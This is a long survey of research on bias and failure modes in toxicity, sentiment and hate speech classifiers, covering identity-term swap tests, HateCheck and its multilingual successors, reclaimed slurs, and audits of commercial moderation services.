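*J* is the ordinary penalty for a wrong prediction when the correct label is *y*. The function g gives the model's logit, its output before conversion to a probability, and λ sets the weight given to the swaps. To save computation, the program picks one random swap for each comment.

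The repairs used 35 identity terms, and Garg and colleagues kept 12 others for testing. The first two columns of results below give average gaps on short non-toxic comments from another forum. The last two give the average difference between groups in the share of correct answers.

| Model | Gap, training terms | Gap, held-out terms | Group difference, non-toxic | Group difference, toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
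| No repair | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.084 | 0.082 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.039 | 0.114 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.065 | 0.083 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.058 | 0.078 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 | 0.039 | 0.104 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.041 | 0.112 |

The strongest penalty removed nearly all of the gap for the training terms but only about a sixth of it for the held-out terms. Logit pairing does generalize better than blindness, as the paper concludes, but the improvement is small and doesn't grow steadily with λ, so some of it may be due to chance. A developer who repairs a model this way can expect most of the benefit to be limited to the terms used in training.

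Blindness has a gap of zero by design, because the model can't distinguish the listed terms. But the blind model gave "Some people are gay" a toxicity score of 0.61, and gave the same score when "gay" was replaced with "straight", "Jewish" or "Muslim". With a threshold of 0.5, it wrongly labels all four sentences toxic. Logit pairing with λ = 5 scored the same sentences 0.13 or 0.14.

None of the repairs noticeably changed how well the models ranked ordinary comments by toxicity, but the model with λ = 5 got worse at detecting toxic comments that mention a group. It missed 83 that the unrepaired model had caught, and caught 20 that the unrepaired model had missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 had asymmetric swaps. A model that had learned to ignore the identity term would be expected to miss those 27, but this doesn't explain the other 56.

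Applying the penalty only to non-toxic comments didn't avoid the problem. With λ = 1, the gap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029. Garg and colleagues found that training had made the model's internal representations of the identity terms nearly alike, and the model uses the same representations for every comment.

### Templates with known labels

The work on gaps builds on an earlier test from Jigsaw, a group within Google. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) reported that toxicity models gave high scores to statements like "I am a gay man", and traced this to the training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, so the models had learned to associate the word with toxicity.

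To measure the effect, they put 51 identity terms into templates such as "I hate all ..." and "... people are just like everyone else", which produced 77,000 labeled examples, half of them toxic. They then compared the false positive rate for each term *t*, the share of harmless examples that the model calls toxic, with the overall rate:

`false positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|`

This compares error rates, but every term appears in the same sentences, so a difference in topics can't cause the result.

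Dixon and colleagues then added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data, chosen to balance the overrepresented terms. The sum fell from 74.1 to 52.9, so much of the problem remained, but adding 4,620 random passages instead raised it to 77.7. With 51 terms, the sum for one model can't exceed 51, so these figures probably combine the ten versions of each model that the researchers trained. If so, the average difference per term fell from about 0.15 to 0.10 with the balancing passages.

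### Emotion scores for men, women and two sets of names

The Equity Evaluation Corpus uses identity swaps to test sentiment analysis systems. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, wrote 11 templates, such as "The conversation with ... was heartbreaking", and generated 8,640 sentences from them. The sentences refer to people either by paired terms, such as "my mom" and "my dad", or by first names common among African Americans or European Americans. Entrants in a 2018 competition had to run their systems on these sentences without knowing what they were for. Fifty teams made 219 submissions, each scoring either the strength of one emotion or how positive the writer felt, from 0 to 1.

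Depending on the task, 75% to 86% of the submissions consistently gave higher scores to sentences about one gender, and 76% to 92% to sentences with one set of names. These differences often matched stereotypes. For sadness, 35 of 46 submissions scored sentences with African American names higher and five scored them lower. For joy, 30 of 45 scored sentences with European American names higher.

The differences were mostly small. Among submissions with a significant gender difference, that difference averaged at most 0.03, although changing one word moved a single score by as much as 0.34. Kiritchenko and Mohammad leave open whether a bias of 3% matters, because that depends on the application.

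Submissions with no significant difference weren't necessarily less sensitive to gender. On the anger task, their scores for the paired sentences differed by about 0.04 in each direction, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 for the others. The statistical test uses the average signed difference, so large differences in opposite directions cancel out. Garg's gap uses absolute differences, so it would have included them. Most of the submissions with no significant difference also performed poorly on ordinary tweets.

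The wording of the templates also matters. Seshadri and colleagues later reworded one of them, along with other templates, and the new wording sometimes changed the conclusion about gender bias.

### Names of famous people

Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, used 4,000 real comments from Facebook, Reddit and a fitness forum instead of templates. They replaced a pronoun in each comment with the names of controversial public figures. The difference between a comment's highest and lowest toxicity scores averaged 0.10 to 0.12. The difference in sentiment scores averaged 0.36 to 0.42, on a scale twice as wide. In a simpler example, the toxicity model scored "I hate Justin Timberlake" at 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" at 0.69.

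Some names carry meaning, so "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" should get very different sentiment scores. Prabhakaran and colleagues accept this but argue that trends across many comments still indicate bias. Their choice of names weakens the argument, because they used the names of controversial people, which are the most likely to change what a comment means.

They also estimate that roughly 10% to 40% of the comments labeled toxic could change label when a name replaces the pronoun. This probably overstates the change, because the estimate comes from a Jaccard distance, which counts comments that become toxic as well as those that become non-toxic. If 20 of 100 toxic comments become non-toxic and 20 others become toxic, the distance is 1 − 80/120, or 0.33, although only 20% of the original toxic comments changed.

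Scores changed more for mild comments than for very toxic ones. Averaging over all comments hides this pattern, so *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (2021) used 33 templates that cover a range of toxicity.

### "Who is a doctor?"

Some swaps have a known correct answer. Ribeiro and colleagues gave a BERT question-answering model sentences like "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked "Who is a doctor?" They then exchanged the men's and women's names, and repeated the test with "secretary". The model's failure rates were:

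| Job | Correct answer is the woman | Correct answer is the man |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 89.1% | 3.2% |
| Secretary | 4.0% | 60.5% |

The model was already poor at negation, and failed 67.5% of a more general set of such questions. But if it had only misunderstood "not", both columns would be affected about equally. The large differences, and their reversal between the two jobs, show that the model often chose the person whose gender fitted the stereotype. The sentence states who the doctor is, so this test doesn't require a judgment about whether the swap should matter.

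CheckList also has a much easier fairness test, which swaps identity terms in sentences like "I am a ... woman". The three commercial sentiment services passed, always predicting "neutral". BERT always predicted negative for "black", "atheist", "gay" and "lesbian" and positive for "Asian" and "straight". Ribeiro and colleagues say that passing shows only that a model isn't unfair enough to fail such simple tests.

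### Large language models as classifiers

Swap tests still find differences in recent models. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) asked four large language models to classify HateCheck sentences as hateful or not. They used the 421 templates, 325 of them hateful, that HateCheck fills with the same seven groups. All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and non-hateful sentences) above 0.95 on the whole suite.

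Swapping only the group changed the label for 10.5% of the hateful templates with Hy4 Preview, 6.2% with DeepSeek Flash, 2.2% with GLM-5.3-Flash and 0.9% with MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Wang and Song then compared each group's error rate with the average for the other six groups on the same templates. Hy4 missed 32 of the 325 hateful statements about women, or 9.8%, which was 8.3 percentage points above the average for the other groups. DeepSeek's gap for women was 4.4 points. Researchers first reported a gap of this kind for women in 2021, when they tested much older classifiers with HateCheck.

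The models also had to explain their answers. When Hy4 missed a sentence like "I really can't stand women like you", its explanation often described the sentence as personal dislike or as aimed at one individual. When the same sentence was about another group, the explanation mentioned that the group was protected. Wang and Song found this contrast in 22 of 30 templates. A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached the answer, so the contrast is better evidence that Hy4's stated criteria were inconsistent than of why it missed the sentences.

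HateCheck's definition of hate speech lists sex as a protected characteristic, but adding the definition to the prompt didn't close the gap. One model also began to miss more attacks on immigrants, a group the definition doesn't name.

The results for harmless sentences were different. Across the whole suite, the models seemed to flag some groups' harmless sentences more than others', but most of this difference disappeared when Wang and Song compared identical templates. It came largely from reclaimed slurs (insults that members of a group use about themselves), which HateCheck includes only for some groups. The swap test correctly shows that the group's name wasn't the cause. But people who use those words still have more of their harmless posts flagged, and a swap test can't measure this when other groups have no equivalent word.

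### What changing one word leaves the same

Real comments about different groups also differ in topic, slang, dialect and the other people and places they mention. *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (Lohia, 2022) gives the example of a statue of Christ in a church. Changing only "Christ" puts a statue of Vishnu in the church, and changing only "church" puts the statue of Christ in a temple. One comment that *Lost in Moderation* (2025) uses to test moderation services complains about what the Muslim world is doing to Christians. After the swap, it complains about what the Christian world is doing to Christians.

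Lohia changes several words together, so that "She is going to church" can become "He is going to temple". He measures bias by the flip rate, the share of texts for which at least one swap changes the label. He takes a higher rate as a sign that the method has found more unfairness, but some of the increase may come from testing more versions of each text, and any swap that damages the meaning also raises the rate.

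The same problem affects data in tables. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) notes that changing only a person's recorded group leaves features that depend on it at their old values. Its alternative is to ask a language model to change those features too, where a causal path is plausible. This makes the altered record more realistic, but the result depends on the model's assumptions about each group.

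Some social scientists object to changing a person's race while keeping everything else fixed, because race is a social category tied to much of a person's life. Garg and colleagues reply that they change words in a text, not anyone's identity. That answers the objection but limits what a small gap in the model's outputs can show. For example, a model could pass every swap and still flag harmless posts in African American English, because replacing "Black" with "white" leaves the dialect unchanged.

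Testing on real comments avoids this limit. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, collected online comments, had crowdworkers mark which identities each one mentions, and compared the distributions of a model's scores across the groups. These comments keep their original topics and slang, but if the scores differ, the tester can't tell whether the identity term or something else in the comments caused the difference.

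## Functional tests for hate speech detectors

Swapping identity terms tests only one way a hate speech detector can fail. A detector may also miss a threat because of a misspelling, or flag someone for objecting to another person's abuse. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020; final version 2021) introduced *HateCheck*, a suite that tests 29 functionalities of this kind. They followed CheckList's approach but put more work into deciding what to test and checking the labels.

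HateCheck defines hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at its members for belonging to it. The protected characteristics include race, religion, sex, disability and sexual orientation, broadly in line with British, American and EU law. Every label in the suite depends on this definition. For example, "Artists are parasites to our society" is abusive, but it is labeled non-hateful because artists aren't a protected group.

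### From 59 candidates to 29 tests

The researchers interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organizations that deal with online hate. Few of the employees had a technical background, but most had received online hate themselves. One of the interview questions was what moderation systems get wrong. One person replied that when people quote an abusive post to call out its author, "that will get picked up by the system".

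That complaint led to two tests of counter-speech, meaning direct replies opposing hate speech. One covers replies that quote the hateful words, and the other covers replies that only refer to them.

The interviews and a review of earlier research produced 59 candidate functionalities. Röttger and colleagues kept those they could test with a single English text, without images or earlier messages, and with clearly labeled cases. Of the 29 that remained, 18 cover kinds of hateful content and 11 cover non-hateful content that resembles it. They wrote each non-hateful case as a contrast to a hateful one, with as few changes as possible, as in "I love immigrants" and "I hate immigrants". They also tested slurs and swearing separately, so that they could tell which one a model fails on.

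The suite began with 3,901 cases. The researchers generated 3,495 of them from 460 templates by filling in slurs or the names of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. They wrote the other 406 individually.

Ten trained annotators then checked the labels, with five judging each case. Fleiss' kappa was 0.93, and at least four of the five annotators agreed with the intended label in 99.4% of cases. The researchers removed the 22 cases that did not reach this level of agreement, along with every other case from the same templates, because removing only the unclear version of a template, such as the one about Muslims, would have left that group with fewer cases than the others. In all, they removed 173 cases and kept 3,728.

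### What the suite leaves out

Agreement was high partly because the researchers avoided subjects people disagree about. They left out humor because, as one interviewee pointed out, whether a joke is hateful depends heavily on the reader's values.

This makes a failed case convincing evidence against the detector, since few people would defend its answer. But moderators also have to decide what to do about jokes, and HateCheck doesn't show how a detector will treat them. If most abuse on a forum takes the form of jokes, a detector could pass every test and still be of little use there.

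HateCheck also has no cases that depend on the rest of a conversation, and none that attack someone for two characteristics at once. One interviewee, a Black woman, described receiving abuse that was both racist and sexist.

### Results for four detectors

Röttger and colleagues tested two BERT models and two commercial services. They had fine-tuned one BERT model on about 25,000 labeled tweets and the other on about 100,000. The first service, Perspective from Google's Jigsaw, gives a text a percentage score for "identity attack", and they counted posts scoring above 50% as hateful. The second, Two Hat's SiftNinja, rates hate as absent, mild, bad or severe, and they counted posts with any rating except "absent" as hateful.

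The table gives each detector's accuracy on all cases with each label, followed by some of the individual tests:

| Test | Correct label | BERT, 25,000 tweets | BERT, 100,000 tweets | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hateful cases | Hateful | 75.5% | 65.5% | 89.5% | 9.0% |
| All non-hateful cases | Non-hateful | 36.0% | 48.5% | 48.2% | 86.6% |
| Strong dislike ("I hate [group]") | Hateful | 88.6% | 90.7% | 98.6% | 7.9% |
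| Positive statement ("I love [group]") | Non-hateful | 21.7% | 52.9% | 54.0% | 100.0% |
| Neutral mention ("I live with two [group]") | Non-hateful | 20.6% | 58.7% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Dehumanizing insult ("[Group] are scum") | Hateful | 91.4% | 80.7% | 98.6% | 10.0% |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | Non-hateful | 26.6% | 32.9% | 15.6% | 79.8% |
| Counter-speech that refers to hate | Non-hateful | 29.1% | 29.8% | 18.4% | 79.4% |
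| Negated hate ("No [group] deserves to die") | Non-hateful | 12.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| Swearing at a group | Hateful | 82.9% | 72.9% | 100.0% | 1.4% |
| Other swearing | Non-hateful | 99.0% | 100.0% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| Slur used as an insult | Hateful | 60.4% | 41.0% | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Reclaimed slur | Non-hateful | 39.5% | 33.3% | 28.4% | 18.5% |
| Extra spaces inside words | Hateful | 43.9% | 37.6% | 74.0% | 22.5% |

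Perspective had the highest overall accuracy, at 76.6%, but a program that labeled everything hateful would have scored 68.8%. Both BERT models scored lower than that. Perspective recognized every threat in the suite, but it also flagged nearly every sentence like "No Muslim deserves to die" and more than 80% of the counter-speech.

SiftNinja missed 91% of the hateful cases, so its high accuracy on non-hateful ones comes mostly from flagging very little. It did often flag slurs, whether or not they were used hatefully.

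Both BERT models flagged too much text as hateful. Hateful tweets made up only about 5% of each training set, and the researchers gave them extra weight in training, which may have caused the excess flags.

A site that uses Perspective can flag less counter-speech by setting a cutoff above 50%, but it would also miss more hate. The published accuracies don't show whether any cutoff would separate hate from counter-speech well.

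### Keyword matching or reading

The contrasts help show whether a detector responds to a few words or to the whole sentence. One of HateCheck's counter-speech examples calls statements like "[group] are scum" deeply hurtful. Because it quotes the entire insult, a detector that only matches those words will give the insult and the counter-speech the same label and get one of them wrong. Its accuracies on the two tests would then add up to roughly 100%, compared with 200% for a detector that classified every sentence correctly.

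The sum is 114% for Perspective (98.6% on the dehumanizing insults and 15.6% on the quotations), 118% and 114% for the BERT models, and 90% for SiftNinja. All four sums are much closer to 100% than to 200%, though this is only a rough check because the two tests contain different numbers of cases and not all of them match.

Perspective reaches 198% on swearing, which Röttger and colleagues take as evidence that it can distinguish between different uses of a swearword. But the hateful cases name a protected group, while the paper's example of non-hateful swearing is someone wanting to leave a place. A detector could pass both tests by looking for a swearword together with a group's name. The BERT model trained on 25,000 tweets may have relied on names in this way, since it also flagged 79% of neutral statements that mention a group.

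The two BERT models have the same architecture but got quite different results, which suggests that such behavior depends a great deal on the training data. Röttger and colleagues recommend training on more examples of negated hate, reclaimed slurs and counter-speech.

### Accuracy for different groups

On the 421 templates that cover all seven groups, the BERT model trained on 25,000 tweets correctly labeled 34.9% of the sentences about women, compared with 69% to 74% for every other group. The other BERT model correctly labeled 52.3% of the sentences about women and only 37.1% of those about disabled people.

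Perspective's accuracy was between 79.6% and 80.8% for every group, but this is weak evidence that it treats the groups alike. Because 325 of the 421 templates are hateful, a program that labeled everything hateful would score 77.2% for every group, only slightly below Perspective.

### Reclaimed slurs depend on the speaker

The suite has 81 cases of slurs that a group has reclaimed for its own use, and a detector's accuracy on them depends almost entirely on the word. In this table the f-word is a slur for gay men, not the common swearword, and the q-word is another slur for gay people:

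| Reclaimed word | Cases | BERT, 25,000 tweets | BERT, 100,000 tweets | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A form of the n-word | 19 | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The f-word, short form | 16 | 0.0% | 6.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The f-word, long form | 16 | 0.0% | 6.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The q-word | 15 | 0.0% | 73.3% | 80.0% | 0.0% |
| The b-word | 15 | 100.0% | 93.3% | 73.3% | 100.0% |

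Perspective failed completely on three of the words and did fairly well on the other two, which averages out to 28.4% on the whole test. A different mix of words would have produced a very different score.

The expected output is also less certain here than elsewhere in HateCheck. In one case, the speaker uses a form of the n-word in a boast about themselves. The non-hateful label depends on the speaker being Black, which nothing in the sentence confirms. HateCheck otherwise excludes cases that need outside context, and the cases here come close to breaking that rule.

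In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) measured how much a speaker's group membership affects whether people judge a post to be hate speech. They collected 300 posts containing the n-word, the f-word or the b-word, and recruited 21 annotators from the Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities. For each post containing the slur aimed at their own group, the annotators decided twice whether a moderation system should report it as hate speech, once assuming the author belonged to the group and once assuming the author didn't.

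The researchers then compared Perspective's identity-attack score for each post with the share of annotators who would report it. For the n-word, the average difference was 0.42 when the supposed author was Black and 0.14 when not, so Perspective's scores were close to the annotators' judgments of posts by outsiders. For the f-word, the average difference was almost the same for insiders (0.31) and outsiders (0.30). For the b-word, it was slightly smaller for insiders (0.18) than for outsiders (0.22).

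A detector that receives only the text has to give both authors the same score, so it can't match both sets of judgments. A platform could give the detector information about the author, but it would then have to ask users about their race or sexuality, or guess.

Community members also disagreed with each other. Their agreement on whether and how an author had reclaimed the n-word was only 0.05 on Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa. Each word had six to nine annotators, most of them recruited through networks of AI researchers, so these figures don't represent whole communities. But they suggest that real posts are much less clear than HateCheck's sentences. The reclaimed-slur test can identify a detector that treats the word alone as proof of hate, but it can't be used to determine the right answer for an ambiguous post.

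### More languages and model-written cases

Several later suites extend HateCheck. Hatemoji covers hate expressed with emoji, and GPT-HateCheck uses cases written by a language model. *Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) covers the most languages, with tests in Arabic, Dutch, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Mandarin, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish.

Native speakers adapted the 36,582 cases in Multilingual HateCheck rather than translating them literally. Each language has seven protected groups chosen for local relevance, such as lower-caste people in Hindi. The suite also includes local ways of disguising hate, such as replacing a Mandarin character with another that sounds the same. It omits reclaimed slurs because most of the languages had no direct equivalent, so a detector can score well without being tested on them, although they are one of the hardest tests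 in HateCheck.

Annotators disagreed more often than they had in English. The language experts attributed most of the disagreement to annotators not following the guidelines, and kept every case. They also published the individual judgments so that users can filter out disputed cases.

Röttger and colleagues fine-tuned a multilingual model on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese posts and tested it using macro F1, which averages the scores for hateful and non-hateful content and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. The model scored 84.7 on held-out Spanish posts but only 69.5 on the Spanish suite. It scored slightly higher on the Mandarin suite, at 71.5, although it had not been fine-tuned on any Mandarin posts.

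Accuracy on negated hate was low in every language, from 10.0% in Hindi to 43.6% in Mandarin. On counter-speech that quotes hate, it ranged from 10.3% in Arabic to 61.4% in Polish. The weakness found in English therefore wasn't due to English wording alone.

SGHateCheck covers four languages used in Singapore: Malay, Mandarin, Tamil and Singlish, the local form of English. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) extends this work to Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Local experts consulted each country's laws to choose the protected groups, which include people living with HIV in the Philippines and Vietnam. Language models drafted translations of 655 templates, and native speakers corrected the drafts. Annotators then checked 16,415 of the resulting cases, and the researchers kept 13,579.

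The researchers also used SEA-LION, a language model for Southeast Asia, to write 19,802 further cases in a more casual style. Many models refuse to write hateful text, and the researchers chose SEA-LION partly because it refused less often than the alternative they tried. Refusals may still have left some kinds of hate out of the suite.

The bigger problem is that many of these cases don't test what they should. Native speakers checked 100 cases per language and scored how well each matched its intended functionality. The average score was 0.70 in Thai, 0.65 in Vietnamese, 0.61 in Tagalog and 0.47 in Indonesian, where 1 means every case matched. Ng and colleagues report that 72% of the cases were of high quality, but their criteria for high quality can't have required a match with the functionality, since the match scores are lower. A developer could use these cases to estimate overall accuracy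 on casual language, but a failure on an Indonesian case listed under "negation" may have nothing to do with negation.

Before the researchers fine-tuned the open models on hate speech from social media, OpenAI's o3, a 2025 reasoning model, had the best F1 scores on the hand-checked cases, from 80.2 in Thai to 89.0 in Indonesian. Afterward, the open model Gemma did slightly better than o3 in Thai (82.3) and Vietnamese (88.7). On the model-written Indonesian cases, o3 scored 81.5. Their casual style may make them harder, but annotators also disagreed with their intended labels more often, so labeling errors could explain part of the drop. Across the models tested, accuracy was lowest on counter-speech. Fine-tuning helped the open models on counter-speech too, but many still did worse than chance.

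### Large language models and moderation classifiers

Early ChatGPT models showed some of the same faults as BERT in such tests. Wang and Song cite a 2024 evaluation in which GPT-3.5 also did worse on hate against women. Later results are more informative about current systems, though they vary widely between models.

*A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports HateCheck errors for three open models, averaged over prompts that defined hate speech in different ways. These are the error rates on some of the non-hateful tests:

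| Non-hateful test | Llama-3 | Mistral | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | 93.8% | 76.6% | 84.8% |
| Counter-speech that refers to hate | 80.5% | 42.1% | 68.9% |
| Reclaimed slurs | 70.7% | Under 24% | 48.3% |
| Abuse of an individual | 62.1% | 33.6% | 44.4% |
| Negated hate | 37.0% | Under 24% | 22.0% |

All three models handled negated hate much better than Perspective, which had an error rate of 96.2% on it in 2020. But Llama-3 did even worse than Perspective on quoted counter-speech. Mistral raised fewer false alarms but missed more hate, including 42.5% of implicit insults.

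The four models that Wang and Song tested in September 2026 were far more accurate overall. MiniMax M3.1 Flash classified 146 of the 173 cases of quoted counter-speech correctly, compared with 27 for Perspective. In its explanations for the 27 it got wrong, MiniMax often identified the text as a quotation but gave the repeated derogatory phrase as its reason for flagging it. If those explanations reflect how it decided, MiniMax interpreted the sentences correctly but applied a stricter rule than HateCheck's. Some platforms might want that rule, although it would silence people who report abuse.

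All four models mislabeled the same 26 cases, when about three would be expected if their errors were unrelated. In 24 of these, the abuse targets an individual or an unprotected group, as in "You are human garbage." HateCheck labels such cases non-hateful, but the prompt asked about hate speech without defining it. A different understanding of the term explains these failures better than poor reading does. Wang and Song repeated part of the test with HateCheck's definition in the prompt, but only on templates that name a protected group, so the repeat doesn't show whether the definition would prevent these errors.

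Some recent models instead make more errors on hateful content than on non-hateful content. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) tested HIPPO, a language model trained to handle harmful content, on HateCheck in several languages. After full training on mostly English material, its accuracy in other languages fell on some functionalities but stayed nearly perfect on non-hateful content.

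Reclaimed slurs remain difficult even for models built for moderation. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) report that Perspective is deprecated and that platforms are turning to language models instead. They tested four moderation models and four general-purpose ones on the 300 posts from *IYKYK*, using the annotators' majority vote as the correct label. Every system's agreement with those labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between −0.10 and 0.30, and for the n-word it was almost always below zero.

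About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have 59% accuracy. WildGuard, a moderation model from the research institute AllenAI, flagged every reclaimed post as harmful and had 37% accuracy. The comparison is somewhat unfair to WildGuard, because AllenAI designed it to screen conversations with chatbots, not social media posts. The kappas were also low partly because the annotators agreed so little on the correct labels.

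Chance and Chang then tried changing the instructions. Google's ShieldGemma scores a text against a written policy, so they added a statement that reclaimed language doesn't violate it. ShieldGemma's F1 score for recognizing reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain of any system. But the new instruction lowered its violation scores by an average of 0.06 for derogatory posts and 0.13 for reclaimed ones. Most of the gain therefore came from flagging fewer posts of both kinds, and a platform that made this change would risk missing more abuse.

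## Audits of commercial language services

To run HateCheck on Perspective and SiftNinja, Röttger and colleagues had to use them as any customer would. An outside auditor sends text to a service's API and receives labels or scores. If the service returns scores, the auditor also chooses a threshold, the score above which a text counts as hateful. The auditor can't see the training data and often can't tell which version of the model gave the answer. In *Lost in Moderation*, a 2025 audit of five moderation services, David Hartmann and five colleagues found that Amazon, Microsoft and Perspective did not disclose the date or version of their models.

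Prices and rate limits restrict how many tests an auditor can run. At the prices listed in the audit, a million texts of up to 100 characters would cost $500 with Google, $400 with Microsoft and $100 with Amazon. Perspective was free but accepted only one request per second unless Jigsaw raised the limit. At that rate, a million requests would take nearly 12 days.

Undocumented behavior can also distort test results. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation didn't mention. An auditor who put an insult at the end of a long comment would have recorded a miss, although the model never received the insult.

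### Sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon

Ribeiro and colleagues ran CheckList on three commercial sentiment services in November 2019 and got similar results in April 2020. These are some of the failure rates:

| Test | Example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated negative | "The food is not poor." | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% |
| Negation at the end | "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% |
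| Opinion that has changed | "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it." | 41.0% | 36.6% | 42.2% |
| Changed location | "Cuba" becomes "Canada" | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Added link or Twitter handle | A random link at the end of a tweet | 9.6% | 13.4% | 24.8% |

In both negation tests, positive and neutral are acceptable answers, so Microsoft's and Amazon's services must have labeled every sentence with the negation at the end as negative. The results for links are harder to defend than those for locations, because a random link contains no information about the airline. A company that analyzes tweets would have good reason to worry about Amazon's 24.8%.

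The published table is a selection of tests with high failure rates, so averaging a column wouldn't give a service's overall error rate.

BERT and RoBERTa, trained only on film reviews, each beat all three services on 11 of 15 tests, excluding the two where "neutral" is the only right answer. Ribeiro and colleagues put this slightly too strongly when they expressed surprise that the models did better on almost every test that didn't depend on predicting "neutral". Both models won all eight tests made from templates, but each won only three of the seven made by editing real tweets. They therefore had no consistent advantage on tweets, which the services were sold to analyze.

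After its session with the researchers, Microsoft's team planned to fix the newly found bugs in the next version of its model. Any fixes were incomplete, since people using AdaTest still found many failures in Microsoft's service in the study published in 2022.

### Five moderation services on labeled text

*Lost in Moderation* audited OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator and Perspective. The auditors sent these services more than five million queries in English between March and August 2024.

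The audit began with ordinary labeled data from four collections. Civil Comments contains long comments written by people, and HateXplain contains short posts. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) and ToxiGen, which is partly machine-written, focus on implicit hate, which demeans a group without slurs or open threats. One ToxiGen statement links a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin.

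Each service scores a text in several categories, such as "insult" or "identity attack". The auditors chose the categories that best matched each collection and used the highest score. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of hateful texts that the service missed, and the second is the share of harmless texts that it wrongly flagged:

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
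|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8.1% / 7.5% | 20.0% / 44.2% | 25.1% / 12.9% | 51.9% / 7.2% |
| Google | 1.8% / 58.4% | 4.0% / 76.8% | 22.4% / 50.3% | 35.5% / 39.1% |
| Microsoft | 28.1% / 20.4% | 10.3% / 61.2% | 42.0% / 32.0% | 63.9% / 16.4% |
| OpenAI | 25.6% / 17.1% | 8.9% / 41.1% | 53.4% / 9.0% | 33.2% / 5.6% |
| Perspective | 20.9% / 3.3% | 20.6% / 42.3% | 55.0% / 21.8% | 75.4% / 1.2% |

The 33.2% miss rate listed for OpenAI on ToxiGen is probably a mistake. Half of the ToxiGen texts were hateful, so that miss rate would put accuracy at about 81%, but the audit reports 70.3%. A miss rate of about 54% would match the reported accuracy.

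All five services missed more hate in SBIC and ToxiGen than in the other two collections. The collections also differ in length and source, so implicit wording may not explain the whole difference. Google's service missed the least hate in three of the four collections, and perhaps in ToxiGen too if OpenAI's figure there is wrong. However, it also flagged the most harmless text in all four. On Civil Comments, for example, it missed 1.8% of the hateful comments but flagged 58.4% of the harmless ones.

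 On Civil Comments, for example, it missed only 1.8% of the hateful comments but flagged 58.4% of the harmless ones.

Perspective's results depended on the choice of test data. The auditors also measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen hateful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 50%. Jigsaw reported an AUC of 97% to 99% on its own held-out data. In the audit, Perspective reached 97.2% on Civil Comments, which Jigsaw also published, but only 70% to 83% on the other three collections.

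The results also varied by group. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were harmless, so it wrongly flagged at least 185 of those 200. To compare groups, the auditors used a version of AUC calculated on texts about one group mixed with an equal number drawn from the whole collection. On ToxiGen, OpenAI's service scored between 82% and 93% for every group, while Microsoft's scored 49% for LGBTQIA+ people and Google's scored 41% for disabled people. Some samples were small, with only 202 ToxiGen texts about women.

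According to the audit's summary, the services missed implicit hate especially often when it targeted LGBTQIA+ people. The discussion of the group results instead emphasizes disabled people and, for Microsoft's service, also Asian and Latino people. The finding that all five services have trouble detecting implicit hate is therefore better supported than any ranking of the groups affected.

### Swapped terms

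Labeled texts about different groups also differ in topic and difficulty, so the auditors next used edited sentences. They paired 34 terms for marginalized groups with terms for dominant ones, such as "gay" with "straight". This produced 25,738 pairs from Dixon and colleagues' templates and 9,190 from real HateXplain posts. For each pair, they calculated:

`difference = score with dominant term − score with marginalized term`

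"Being Muslim is fun" scored 0.42 on average across the five services, and "Being Christian is fun" scored 0.36, a difference of −0.06. A negative difference means the marginalized term raised the score.

Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised scores in every service and both sets of sentences. The average difference was −0.24 for "gay" and −0.05 for the broader label "LGBTQ+". Differences for women and Black people were small, and terms for Latino people usually scored lower than "white". Amazon's service had the largest differences for Muslims and Jews, but those differences disappeared in hateful sentences. OpenAI's service seemed the least biased overall.

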